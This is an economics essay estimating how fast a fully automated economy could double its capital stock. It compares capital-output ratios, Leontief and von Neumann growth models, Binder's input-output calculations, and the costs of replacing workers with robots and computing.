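Readers who look up capital-to-income ratios often find higher numbers from Thomas Piketty, who made the subject famous with *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). In *Capital Is Back* (2014), Piketty and Gabriel Zucman found that private wealth in the largest rich economies rose from two or three times annual national income in 1970 to between four and six times in 2010.

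Some of the gap arises because Piketty and Zucman divide by national income, which excludes depreciation. The ordinary American capital stock is already worth 3.8 years of net output, calculated from the Federal Reserve's *IMA Tables* (2026). Most of the remaining gap arises because they measure wealth, meaning what owners could sell, so they include land and claims on foreign countries and value companies at what shareholders would pay for them.

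Share prices can move a lot without any change in the amount of physical capital. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the market value of American non-financial corporations rose by $13 trillion, or 19%, in the Federal Reserve's accounts, while the value of their equipment rose by 2%. Investors may have expected higher profits from new products or market power, but the economy did not need 19% more machinery to produce its output.

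With a wealth ratio of six, the net formula gives a doubling time of 4.2 years, compared with 2.6 for the measured American stock on the same net basis. Most of the extra 1.6 years comes from including land and profits in the ratio, although nobody will manufacture the land or need to replicate the profits. Piketty's ratios are useful for questions about inheritance and inequality, where it doesn't matter whether a fortune consists of machine tools or building plots.

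### A ratio of two prices

The capital-output ratio divides the money value of capital by the money value of output, so it depends on the price of capital goods relative to everything else. General inflation cancels out, but a rise in construction costs alone raises the ratio. In 1974 the value of the American capital stock rose by 19% while GDP rose by 8%, and the ratio went from 2.9 to 3.2. The physical stock cannot have grown by a fifth in a year, so part of the increase must have come from higher prices. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022 the stock gained $18.2 trillion in value, and the Federal Reserve attributes $15.9 trillion of that to price changes.

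This is what the growth formula requires, up to a point. If the price of the bakery's ovens, van and building halved while the price of bread stayed the same, the bakery's ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5, and money reinvested from bread sales would buy twice as much capital. But full automation would greatly change wages and returns on investment, and the prices of capital goods depend on both.

Economists argued over a version of this problem in the 1950s and 1960s. In the Cambridge capital controversy, Joan Robinson and Piero Sraffa, of Cambridge in England, challenged Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Robinson asked what units they measured capital in. A loom and a lorry can be added together only as sums of money. Their prices include interest for the time it took to make them, so the standard theory was circular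 when it used the quantity of capital to explain the rate of interest.

Samuelson gave a clear example in 1966. One method of making a drink uses seven units of labour two years before the drink is ready. Another uses two units three years before and six units one year before. If a unit of labour costs $1 and the yearly interest rate is r, the drinks cost

**7(1 + r)²** and **2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)**

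At zero interest the first method is cheaper, at $7 against $8. At 75% the second is slightly cheaper, at $21.2 against $21.4. Above 100% the first is cheaper again. Ranking the two methods by how much capital they use can't explain this, because the first is cheaper at both low and high interest rates. Samuelson conceded that the critics were right about the logic. Economists kept using a single total for capital, mostly because it was convenient and seemed to work well enough for small changes.

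If a fully automated economy reinvested all its output, the return on capital would be about as high as the growth rate, several times what investors earn now, and anything slow to build would become relatively expensive. The figure of three fairly describes the present capital stock at present prices. Unlike the number of hours a lathe needs to cut a shaft, it can change when prices do, so a list of what each industry physically requires is a safer basis for extrapolation.

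### Are machines expensive because of wages?

One popular argument holds that automation would make the capital-to-output ratio fall sharply. Much of a machine's price ultimately goes to pay workers at its maker and suppliers, so free labour should make machines very cheap. The essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth* makes this case with medical scanners, which often cost more than $1 million each. It argues that they are expensive because skilled people design and build their complicated parts in small numbers.

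Free labour would make capital goods cheaper, but it would also make nearly everything else the economy produces cheaper. If the price of a scanner halves, and so do the prices of haircuts, cars and bread, a year's output is still worth the same number of scanners.

Let a be the share of a capital good's price that ends up as wages, including wages at the firms that supplied the materials, and let b be the same share for output as a whole. Suppose labour becomes free and each machine goes on earning what it earned before. Capital goods then cost (1 − a) of their old price and output costs (1 − b) of its old price, so

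**new v = v × (1 − a) / (1 − b)**

The ratio falls only if a is larger than b, meaning that capital goods are more labour-intensive than output in general. Employees' pay was about 52% of American gross value added in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. The table starts from that share and the present ratio of 3.1, and assumes 5% wear and full reinvestment. Its doubling times, like those in the last table below, are calculated from unrounded ratios.

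| Wages as a share of the price of capital goods | New ratio | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 52% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The essay gives no figures on whether capital goods are more labour-intensive. Trammell estimates that half the price of American computers and electronics ultimately goes to capital. This is almost exactly the average, so it would leave the ratio unchanged. But construction produces most of the capital stock by value, and wages probably make up a larger share of its costs than they do in the economy as a whole. A wage share of 60% would shorten the doubling time by about half a year, a useful but modest reduction.

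A physical example shows the same result. Suppose two machines, with their operators, make one new machine a year. Free operators make the new machine cheaper, but they make the two old ones cheaper by the same percentage, so the capital-to-output ratio in machine-making is still two. Free labour does change how many restaurant meals a machine is worth. If there is one kind of machine and it earns the same return everywhere, the formula moves the ratio for the whole economy to the ratio in machine-making. An estimate that uses the ratio of the industries that make capital goods therefore already allows for free labour, and lowering the machines' value again would count the saving twice.

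The scanner example also contains an argument that passes this test. If a design team's pay is spread over a few hundred scanners, making many thousands would reduce the cost of each one, even at present wages. An economy that mass-produced equipment it now builds in small batches would therefore have a lower capital-to-output ratio.

### Defensible ratios

The highest of the gross ratios below is almost twice the lowest, and which one to use depends on what is supposed to double. The figures are for 2025, except that housing and public structures use their 2024 proportions. Doubling times assume full reinvestment and 5% annual depreciation. Corporate capital actually depreciates at 9% a year, which would raise the shortest doubling time from 1.3 years to 1.4.

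| What is counted | Ratio, years | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed assets and inventories, over GDP | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| All fixed assets, over GDP | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| All fixed assets, over net output (net formula) | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Fixed assets without intellectual property, over GDP | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Non-financial corporations' fixed assets plus public structures | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Fixed assets without housing, over GDP without rents | 2.1 | 1.7 |
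| Non-financial corporations' fixed assets and inventories | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Non-financial corporations' fixed assets | 1.7 | 1.3 |

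## How the mix of sectors changes the answer

The basic formula treats output as a single good. This causes an error at s = 100%, because output includes restaurant meals and rents, which can't be turned into lathes. An economy that reinvests everything has to make capital goods instead of meals, so its growth depends on the combined capital-output ratio of the capital-goods industries and their suppliers. In the United States, that ratio seems to be about half the national average.

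### Machines that make machines

The table divides the main-case economy into a sector that makes capital goods and one that serves households. Housing has its own row within the household sector because houses are so unlike other capital.

| Sector | Capital | Output per year | Capital-output ratio (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital goods | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Households: consumer goods and services | 140 | 70 | 2 |
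| Households: housing | 120 | 10 | 12 |
| **Whole economy** | **300** | **100** | **3** |

Only the houses pull the average up to three. Their ratio of 12 is about what the American figures for housing and rents imply.

Let λ be the share of new capital goods that goes back into making capital goods, and vₘ the capital-output ratio in that sector. The sector then grows at

**g = λ/vₘ − δ**

If the whole economy grows at 1.7% a year and 5% of capital wears out annually, λ, the share of new capital goods that goes back into the capital-goods sector, is about 13%. The other 87% goes to shops, restaurants and houses. If λ were 50%, the capital-goods sector would grow at 20% a year. At 100%, it would grow at 45% a year and double in 1.5 years, rather than the 2.4 years in the basic calculation. Doubling the value of every house would raise the national capital-to-output ratio to 4.2 and the basic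 formula's doubling time to 3.7 years, but the capital-goods sector could still double in 1.5 years.

If λ stays constant below 100%, the household sector eventually grows as fast as the capital-goods sector, because it receives a fixed share of a growing supply of machines. At λ = 100%, the household sector receives no new machines, and its capital shrinks by 5% a year.

Grigory Feldman, a Soviet engineer and economist, set out this argument in *National Income and Its Growth* (1928). He divided industry by whether it adds to capital or only sustains present consumption, and used the ratio between the two capital stocks as the main indicator of how fast an economy could grow. The division matters because equipment is specialised. In his example, a loom can't help build a rolling mill. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis independently developed the same model in the 1950s, and India's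 second five-year plan used it. Both wrote about countries with many workers and few machines, and Feldman assumed that labour was available in any quantity, which full automation would make true of a rich country.

The correction can also go the other way, as it does with Mahalanobis's own numbers. Katano's *Some Characteristics of Professor Mahalanobis' Growth Model* reports his estimates that a rupee invested in capital goods added 0.20 rupees to yearly income, while a rupee invested in consumer industries added between 0.35 and 1.25. Capital goods therefore had an incremental ratio of five years, and consumer goods had a ratio of less than three. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes how planners chose the investment shares to reach growth of about 5% a year. At 0.20, sustaining that rate in the long run means putting a quarter of investment into capital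 goods. Putting all of it there would give 20% growth, which is less than a calculation from India's average ratio would have given.

Mahalanobis's highest figure for output relative to capital was for farming and household industries, where people did most of the work with few tools. An automated economy would need machines for that work too, so it could not count on such a low capital-to-output ratio. But the example does show that we can't assume capital goods are quick to reproduce, because that depends on how much plant their makers and suppliers use.

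Suppliers are also where the two-sector model runs into difficulty. As Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, pointed out, a railway carries building materials as easily as flour, and a power station serves metalworkers and shoemakers alike. Neither belongs in one sector. Weitzman put such industries in a third sector, raw materials, and added the capital that they use to the capital that machine-makers use directly:

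**vₘ = own capital + materials × capital behind the materials**

Suppose machine-makers have $1.20 of plant per dollar of yearly sales and spend 40 cents of each dollar on steel, power and freight. If those suppliers have $2 of plant per dollar of yearly sales, vₘ is 1.20 + 0.40 × 2, or 2.0 years. A machine shop can seem to need little capital because the heavy plant it relies on is at the steelworks. The steelworks also buys machines, and the power station buys steel, so a full calculation has to solve for all the industries at once.

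### Finding the fastest mix

An economy with many industries can't grow as fast as possible just by concentrating on those with the lowest capital-to-output ratios. Suppose production needs only buildings and equipment, and neither wears out. To produce $1 a year, builders need $0.50 of buildings and $0.50 of equipment, while equipment makers need $1.50 of each. The builders' ratio is one and the equipment makers' is three, but the economy still has to make equipment because builders need it to expand.

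| Builders' share of output | Average ratio (years) | Yearly growth of buildings | Yearly growth of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 114% | 29% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 15% | 62% |

The first row has the lowest average ratio, but its new buildings would stand empty for lack of equipment. The scarcer good limits growth, so the economy can sustain only 29% growth with that mix. Sustainable growth is highest when the two sectors are the same size and both goods grow at 50%.

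The mathematician John von Neumann solved the general problem in a talk at Princeton in 1932. The published version, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), describes production as a list of recipes, each of which turns certain quantities of goods into others over one period. A machine used in a recipe comes out one period older and counts as a different good. Any good may have several recipes. The model assumes constant returns to scale, unlimited supplies of labour and natural resources, and reinvestment of everything beyond workers' necessities.

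For any mix of recipes, each good has a ratio of the amount produced to the amount used. The lowest of these ratios is the factor by which the whole economy can expand without running short of any good. Von Neumann proved that some mix maximises this factor, and that the maximum depends only on the recipes. The maximum can be less than one, in which case the economy shrinks whatever mix people choose.

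He also proved that the interest rate in this economy equals its growth rate. Producers drop recipes that cannot pay it.

An existing economy will not start with the ideal mix of sectors, but the maximum growth rate is still useful to planners. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) cites a family of results called turnpike theorems, which show that the best long-run plans stay close to the path of fastest expansion. The name refers to the way a driver on a long journey will make a detour to use a motorway. In Binder's model, an economy takes several years to reach that path, and the maximum rate does not account for this delay.

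### Leontief's tables

Von Neumann had no data, but Wassily Leontief, an economist at Harvard, began collecting suitable data in the 1930s in the form of input-output tables. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That projection covered a modest change over five years, and an automated economy would be a much harder test of the same method.

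Leontief's later, dynamic version tracks where each industry's output goes:

**x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c**

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. A, D and B are matrices, or tables of numbers, with a row for each product and a column for each industry. This A and B are unrelated to the A and B in earlier formulas.

- **A** gives the inputs that an industry uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
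- **D** gives the capital goods that it must buy each year to replace worn-out ones, again per dollar of output.
- **B** gives the stock of each capital good that it needs per dollar of yearly output. Multiplying B by dx/dt, the speed at which output is rising, gives the new capital that expansion requires.
- **c** is what households consume.

To find the maximum balanced growth rate, Binder sets consumption to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate g. Then dx/dt equals gx, and the equation becomes

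**x − Ax − Dx = gBx**

The left side is what remains of each product after industries have taken their materials and replaced worn-out capital. The right side is the amount of that product they need as additional capital to grow at rate g. The two sides must match for steel, concrete, lathes and every other product at once. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns matrices without negative entries, guarantees that there is a fastest growth rate at which they can match, and it gives the relative sizes the industries must have. No industry uses a product that only households buy, so the industry that makes it drops out of the calculation.

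If there is only one product and production uses up no materials, then A is zero, B is v and D is δv. The equation becomes 1 − δv = gv, which is the basic formula with s = 100%. With many products, B has to be combined with A to include the plant used by suppliers and by their suppliers, and so on. *Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory* (2017) calls the result the matrix of full incremental capital intensity. This matrix extends Weitzman's sum to every round of the supply chain.

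### Binder's calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* takes its inputs from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries. Binder uses the 398 for which the list of products and the list of industries match.

The capital matrix takes more work to build. The bureau publishes the value of each industry's equipment and structures, divided into about 60 types of asset. Binder assigns each type to the industry that makes it, so a bank's mainframe counts as demand for computer manufacturers' products. Wear is calculated separately for equipment and structures, because an electronics factory with many short-lived machines loses more than 15% of its capital a year, while a power company loses about 3%.

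Private equipment and structures total about $27 trillion. Industry also depends on public infrastructure, so Binder adds $4.9 trillion of highways and streets, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of publicly owned electric utilities, which brings productive capital to about $34 trillion. Binder allocates highways to industries in proportion to their use of transport, and water systems in proportion to their use of utilities.

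Binder assumes free labour, present running hours and full reinvestment. He also assumes that technology does not improve beyond what automation requires and that new capital becomes productive immediately. Under these assumptions, the economy can grow at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year, which raises output by 84% over twelve months and gives the doubling time of 1.1 years.

Growth at this rate requires a very different mix of industries. The shares below come from a version of the calculation that also includes the cost of robots and computers, which lowers growth only slightly.

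| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1 times |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4 times |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8 times |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4 times |

These six industries' share of output rises from a tenth to more than three fifths. Construction remains the largest, since buildings and other structures make up about half the value of the capital that industries need. Machinery gains the most because every industry needs machines and the sector is now so small. Much of the remaining output comes from the six industries' suppliers, such as power companies, freight carriers and business services.

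The dollar shares are only a rough guide, because relative prices would change as the economy rebalanced. Binder presents the result as growth in physical output rather than converting it into GDP. Doubling every 1.1 years here means twice as many machines, buildings and tonnes of steel. Household living standards need not rise with it, because none of the output in this calculation goes to households.

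The rate is a maximum, and nothing in the model drives an economy towards it. The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about its likelihood. That seems right, because the input-output tables describe what production requires, not whether owners and governments would choose this mix.

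### From two and a half years to one

The basic calculation gives a doubling time of 2.4 years and Binder's gives 1.1, although both assume full reinvestment and existing technology. Almost all of the difference comes from the capital-output ratio.

In the fastest-growing economy, all output net of materials becomes capital. Output therefore equals (g + δ)K, where K is the capital stock, g is its growth rate and δ is the rate at which it wears out. The capital-output ratio is then 1/(g + δ). With growth of 61% and wear of 5% a year, the ratio is 1.5 years. Binder's 398 industries double in the same time as a one-good economy with that ratio.

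| Capital and mix of industries | Ratio (years) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed assets, basic calculation | 3.0 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| Binder's productive capital, today's mix | 1.7 | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Binder's productive capital, fastest-growing mix | 1.5 | 0.61 | 1.1 |

The first drop, from 3.0 to 1.7, comes mostly from leaving out housing. Binder's total also excludes software and other intellectual property, along with schools and most other public buildings. American GDP in 2017 was about $19.6 trillion, so $34 trillion of capital is 1.7 years of output.

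That division may combine figures from different years. Binder dates the input-output tables to 2017 but gives no year for the $27 trillion of private capital. Business equipment and structures were worth 1.04 years of GDP at the end of 2024, and the same multiple of 2017 GDP would be only about $20 trillion. The $27 trillion is closer to the expected figure for about 2022, when GDP was about $26 trillion. With that GDP, the ratio would be only 1.3.

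However, GDP includes rents and government services, which this capital does not produce and which each make up roughly a tenth of GDP. Excluding them raises the 2022 ratio to 1.6, so about 1.7 is reasonable on either reading. The growth rate does not depend on GDP, because Binder divides each industry's capital by that industry's own output. If the capital figures came from a later year than the output figures, rising prices would have made the ratios too high and the growth rate too low.

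The second step changes which businesses use the capital. The $34 trillion still includes restaurants, shops and hotels, and the fastest-growing economy replaces most of them with foundries and machine shops. This shortens the doubling time by only about 0.2 years, from 1.7 to 1.5, compared with 1.1 years for the first step. American machine-makers and their suppliers evidently use somewhat less capital per dollar of output than other businesses, but this difference is small compared with the one between businesses and housing.

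One year is therefore a better estimate than two and a half years for the shortest doubling time of an industrial base. An economy would take longer to double if its housing and consumer services also had to grow at the same pace.

### Other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with 45 sectors. The results for Ireland and Britain are unusable. Ireland's rate of 1.14 is too high because multinational companies book profits there that they earn elsewhere, and Britain's 0.92 reflects a fault in its capital data.

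The other 16 countries have an average growth rate of 0.54 a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years. Germany is the slowest at 0.39, or 1.8 years, and France is the fastest at 0.68, or 1.0 years. Japan's rate is 0.50. The US rate is 0.54 in these data, a little below the 0.61 from its own more detailed tables.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the American result comes from a peculiarity of American industry. It is weaker evidence about which countries could grow fastest. Germany is a leading maker of industrial machinery, so its factories probably don't take 1.8 times as long as French ones to reproduce themselves. Differences in the asset lifetimes that national statisticians assume could explain part of the gap. The sample also includes no large developing countries, where production uses more labour and less machinery.

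### Recipes that can change

Von Neumann let producers choose among many production methods, whereas Binder's tables give each industry one, the average of what American plants did in 2017. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. A wider choice of methods can only raise the maximum rate, so on this point the 0.61 is too low. A fully automated economy also wouldn't need some of the present inputs, such as the lunches a mining company buys for its workers, which the tables count as an input to ore.

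The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives some idea of how much recipes matter. Binder calculated the free-labour growth rate from American tables and found that it has more than halved since 1947. Industry had replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also capital per unit of output. The national capital-output ratio shows no comparable change, so the industries that reproduce capital can evidently change a great deal without moving the national average much.

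Binder then let an automated economy choose the cheapest production method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, for the 97 products that were similar enough to compare. A producer who picks the 1972 method for aluminium must also use 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. This choice of methods, together with other changes such as longer running hours and cheaper, less durable equipment, gives a central estimate for the growth rate of between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

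Binder is less confident in comparisons of inflation-adjusted sales than in comparisons of physical units, such as tonnes of metal, because a machine sold in 1947 is a different product from one sold in 2017. The historical tables are good evidence that assuming fixed recipes makes 0.61 an underestimate, but much weaker evidence of the size of the error.

Assuming that each unit of output always needs the same inputs can also make the estimated doubling time too short. An industry sixteen times larger might need more than sixteen times the inputs if good sites or rich ore became scarce.

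### Dollars, averages and trade

Price changes alter recipes measured in dollars, but they don't alter the maximum growth rate. In the example with buildings and equipment, suppose the price of equipment halves. Builders now need only $0.25 of equipment per dollar of output. Equipment makers have to produce twice as many machines to earn a dollar, so they need $3 of buildings and, at the new price, $1.50 of equipment. The maximum growth rate is still 50%, but builders now account for two thirds of dollar output instead of half.

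The same holds for any number of industries, as long as each makes a single product and charges every buyer the same price. This is an advantage over the national capital-output ratio, which changes whenever construction costs do. But actual industries sell many products. If an industry makes both precision lathes and cheap drills, a dollar of its output doesn't correspond to a fixed physical quantity, and a change in their relative prices can alter the calculated growth rate.

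More detailed tables reduce this problem. Binder attributes the gap between the two American results (0.54 with 45 sectors and 0.61 with 398) to averaging fast and slow industries together. But the two calculations also use different data on capital and on what investment consists of, which may explain some of the gap.

The capital data for the 398 sectors are also less detailed than they appear. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes capital stocks for only about 70 industries, and Binder gives each smaller industry its group's ratio. Binder therefore assigns chip factories the same capital per dollar of sales as other electronics makers, although they probably need far more. Finer data could lower the estimated growth rate if they revealed an essential product that takes an unusual amount of capital to make. Electronics is only 6.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, so an error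 there would matter less than one of the same size in construction.

Productivity also varies between plants in the same industry. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile typically produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that automated management could close about a third of this gap, and attributes the rest to location, pricing and measurement error. The effect on growth is modest because part of the improvement saves labour, which is already cheap in an automated economy.

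Binder also assumes an economy without foreign trade. This is correct for the world as a whole, but the United States imports many of the machines and components that its factories use. The calculation assumes that American industry makes these goods itself, with American recipes, even where few American plants have made them recently. The results for other countries are somewhat reassuring, because economies with quite different industries have broadly similar rates.

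A single country could grow faster for a while by importing the goods that take the most capital to make, but its suppliers would have to keep up. After five years, an economy growing at 0.61 a year would be 21 times its original size, while foreign suppliers growing at 3% a year would be only 16% larger.

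## Replacing workers with robots and computers

Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year by treating labour as free. In practice, the economy would have to build robots and data centres to do the work, and this extra capital would raise the capital-output ratio. But cheap labour would also lower the ratio, because firms could staff each machine better and plants without people would need no offices. At the costs Binder assumes, the increase is small and the reduction is probably larger. If the computing needed to replace a worker costs far more than he assumes, automation could leave the ratio unchanged or raise it.

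### What it costs to replace a worker

Binder prices a mass-produced humanoid robot at $30,000, not counting the computer that controls it. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a robot that runs nearly all the time replaces about four workers. At $70,000 each, those workers would earn $280,000 a year. The robot therefore costs about $0.10 for each dollar of yearly wages it replaces.

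Data centres do the computing for both office work and controlling the robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from a server with eight AI chips, which performs about 30 quadrillion operations a second. Including its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking, the server costs about $425,000. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes one quadrillion operations a second. Because people work less than a quarter of the hours in a year, one server can replace about 130 workers, who would together earn $9.1 million a year. That comes to about $0.05 of computing capital per dollar of yearly wages.

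Multiplying these costs by labour's share of output gives the addition to the ratio:

**added ratio = labour share × (0.10 × share of work that needs a robot body + 0.05)**

If wages are 60% of output and every job needs a robot body, replacing workers adds 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09 years, to the capital-to-output ratio. If the robots cost ten times as much, it adds 0.9 years. In the main case, the ratio rises from 3 to 3.1 at the lower cost or 3.9 at the higher cost, and the doubling time rises from 2.4 years to 2.5 or 3.4 years.

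Adding the same 0.09 or 0.9 to the capital-to-output ratio matters more in Binder's fastest-growing economy, where the ratio is only 1.5. The table compares the resulting growth rates with those from his full model, at present running hours.

| Cost of replacing labour | Growth per year, simple addition | Growth per year, Binder's model | Doubling time in Binder's model (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
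| Free | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Central | 0.57 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Ten times central | 0.36 | 0.33 | 2.1 |

The simple addition accounts for most of the effect. The model's rates are slightly lower, probably because robots and chips wear out faster than 5% a year and data centres also buy electricity and services.

In a later essay, Binder wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. In his own model, however, such an increase lowers the growth rate by two fifths. The economy still doubles in about two years, which is extremely fast by historical standards.

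### Robot prices and working hours

A robot that costs $30,000 and does $260,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks. That doesn't mean the economy could double that quickly, because the robot saves that much only if a building, machine tools and a power supply are already in place, and these make up most of the capital.

Humanoid robots do not yet reliably do a worker's job, so the price of one that can is a forecast. Binder notes that Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Forethought puts the current cost of making a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 and uses $100,000. It assumes that such a robot would do $240,000 of work a year, partly because AI would direct it to work as well as the most productive workers. In Binder's terms, this is $0.42 of robot per dollar of annual wages, four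 times his figure, and it would add 0.25 to the capital-to-output ratio if every job needed a robot.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that integrating an industrial arm into a factory costs several times as much as the arm, because engineers have to plan every movement in advance. Binder expects AI to work out the movements itself, which would remove much of this expense. That saving seems plausible for programming, but less so for the conveyors and fixtures around the arm.

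The cost of replacing a worker depends as much on a robot's working hours as on its price. Binder's estimate of $0.10 per dollar of wages assumes that robots work nearly around the clock, even in the calculation where factories keep their present hours. A robot that works only one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, replaces one worker instead of four and costs $0.43 per dollar of wages. By the simple addition, growth at present hours would then be about 0.50 a year rather than 0.57. The true cost is probably in between, since many plants already run more than one shift and mobile robots could move between sites. Idle time is less of a problem for data centres because they can serve a factory by day and another customer at night.

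On the other hand, most work doesn't need a humanoid robot. Binder classified the tasks of the workers a fully reinvesting economy would need, who are mostly in construction and heavy industry. More than half of the tasks would disappear or could be done remotely. Another 14% are driving machines or reading instruments, which need sensors more than hands. Only 33% require movement and manual dexterity. If robots did only that third, robots and computers together would add 0.05 to the capital-to-output ratio instead of 0.09.

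### How much computing a worker needs

The computing requirement is by far the most uncertain input. It comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which gives a plausible range from a hundredth of Binder's figure to a hundred times it. The brain is also an indirect guide, because an AI system might need much less computing than a brain for a narrow task such as inspecting welds, or much more if its software is inefficient.

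The table varies the computing requirement in Binder's fastest-growing economy while keeping the robot cost at $0.10 per dollar of wages, labour's share at 60% and wear at 5%.

| Computing per worker, relative to Binder's figure | Computing capital per dollar of yearly wages | Added to the ratio (years) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | $0.0005 | 0.0003 | 1.2 |
| The same | $0.05 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
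| 10 times | $0.50 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | $5 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 times | $50 | 30 | None: capital shrinks |

If workers need less computing than Binder assumes, growth barely changes, because computing is already a tiny part of the capital stock. At the top of Carlsmith's range, data centres would be worth twice as much as all other capital combined, so growth would be much slower. The last two rows of the table are also too favourable, because chips lose value much faster than 5% a year.

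However, firms would not automate at those costs. Binder assumes that a server earns its owner about $140,000 a year in rent, or about $1,100 for each worker it replaces. The computing needed to replace each worker could therefore rise about 65-fold before renting servers became as expensive as employing people. That much computing capital would add 1.8 to the capital-to-output ratio. Full automation would thus be possible with AI that costs as much as a person, but the economy would take 2.8 years to double, more than twice as long as Binder calculates.

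In his later essay, Binder argues that AI which began as expensive as human labour would cost a fraction as much within a year. Commenting online as djbinder, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, but again expects them to fall quickly. If they fell tenfold a year, the thousandfold disadvantage would disappear in three years. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on technical progress that the rest of the calculation leaves out.

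A shortage of chips could also slow the process, even if each chip were cheap. Binder doubts that it would, because data centres account for only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy and robot makers for 1.4%. But he says he hasn't investigated semiconductors in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. His tables combine chip factories with other electronics makers when assigning capital, and chips make up about half the value of a data centre.

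### More labour for each machine

Firms economise on workers when wages are high. They buy a conveyor instead of hiring people to carry parts, and they leave a broken machine unrepaired for a while because a spare mechanic would be idle most of the week. If labour cost almost nothing, firms could use more of it and get more output from each machine, which would lower the capital-output ratio.

How far it would fall depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital now receives a third of income and σ is constant. Output is then

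**Y/Y₀ = [⅓(K/K₀)^ρ + ⅔(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

where the subscript 0 marks today's quantities. If labour is free, firms add it until more makes no difference. When σ is between zero and one, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Output per unit of capital levels off, and the ratio approaches

**new v = v × (⅓)^(σ/(1 − σ))**

At σ = 0.5, the exponent is one, so a capital-to-output ratio of 3 falls to 1. At σ = 0.4, it falls to about 1.4. At σ = 0, each machine needs a fixed crew and extra workers add no output, so the ratio stays at 3.

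Robots and computers are not quite free, though, and an economy that uses more labour needs more of them. The next table includes their cost and uses the mix of machines and robots that needs the least total capital. The doubling times assume the central cost, 5% wear and full reinvestment.

| Elasticity (σ) | Ratio with free labour | Ratio at central cost | Ratio at ten times the cost | Doubling time at central cost (years) |
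|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

Whether an automated economy needs less capital per unit of output than today's depends on both the elasticity and the price of computing. At the central price, even a modest elasticity means that better staffing lowers the capital-to-output ratio by more than the added robots and computers raise it. At ten times that price, better staffing only offsets the addition, and the ratio ends up at three or more.

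Most recent estimates of σ are below one. Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey, *σ: The Long and Short of It*, puts it between 0.4 and 0.6. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), find 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole and a lower figure for individual plants. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), found an average of 0.9 across the literature, which fell to 0.3 after they corrected for selective publication and weak methods. Some estimates are higher, including Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's figure of about 1.25 in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). At that value, the capital-to-output ratio would fall towards zero if labour were free, which suggests that the formula no longer describes real factories.

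Even a precise estimate of σ would be a poor guide here, because the published estimates come from wage differences of perhaps tens of per cent, while Binder expects machine labour to cost about 8% of present wages. In the table, a σ of 0.5 means that each dollar of machinery is used with nearly eight times as much labour as it is now. A warehouse might be able to use that much labour, but a paper machine or an oil pipeline probably couldn't. Over such a large change, σ is likely to fall as the useful jobs around each machine run out.

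A measured elasticity σ can include the effect of extra shifts, because adding a night shift is one way to use more labour with the same machine. An estimate that applies σ and then separately lengthens the working day may therefore count part of the gain twice.

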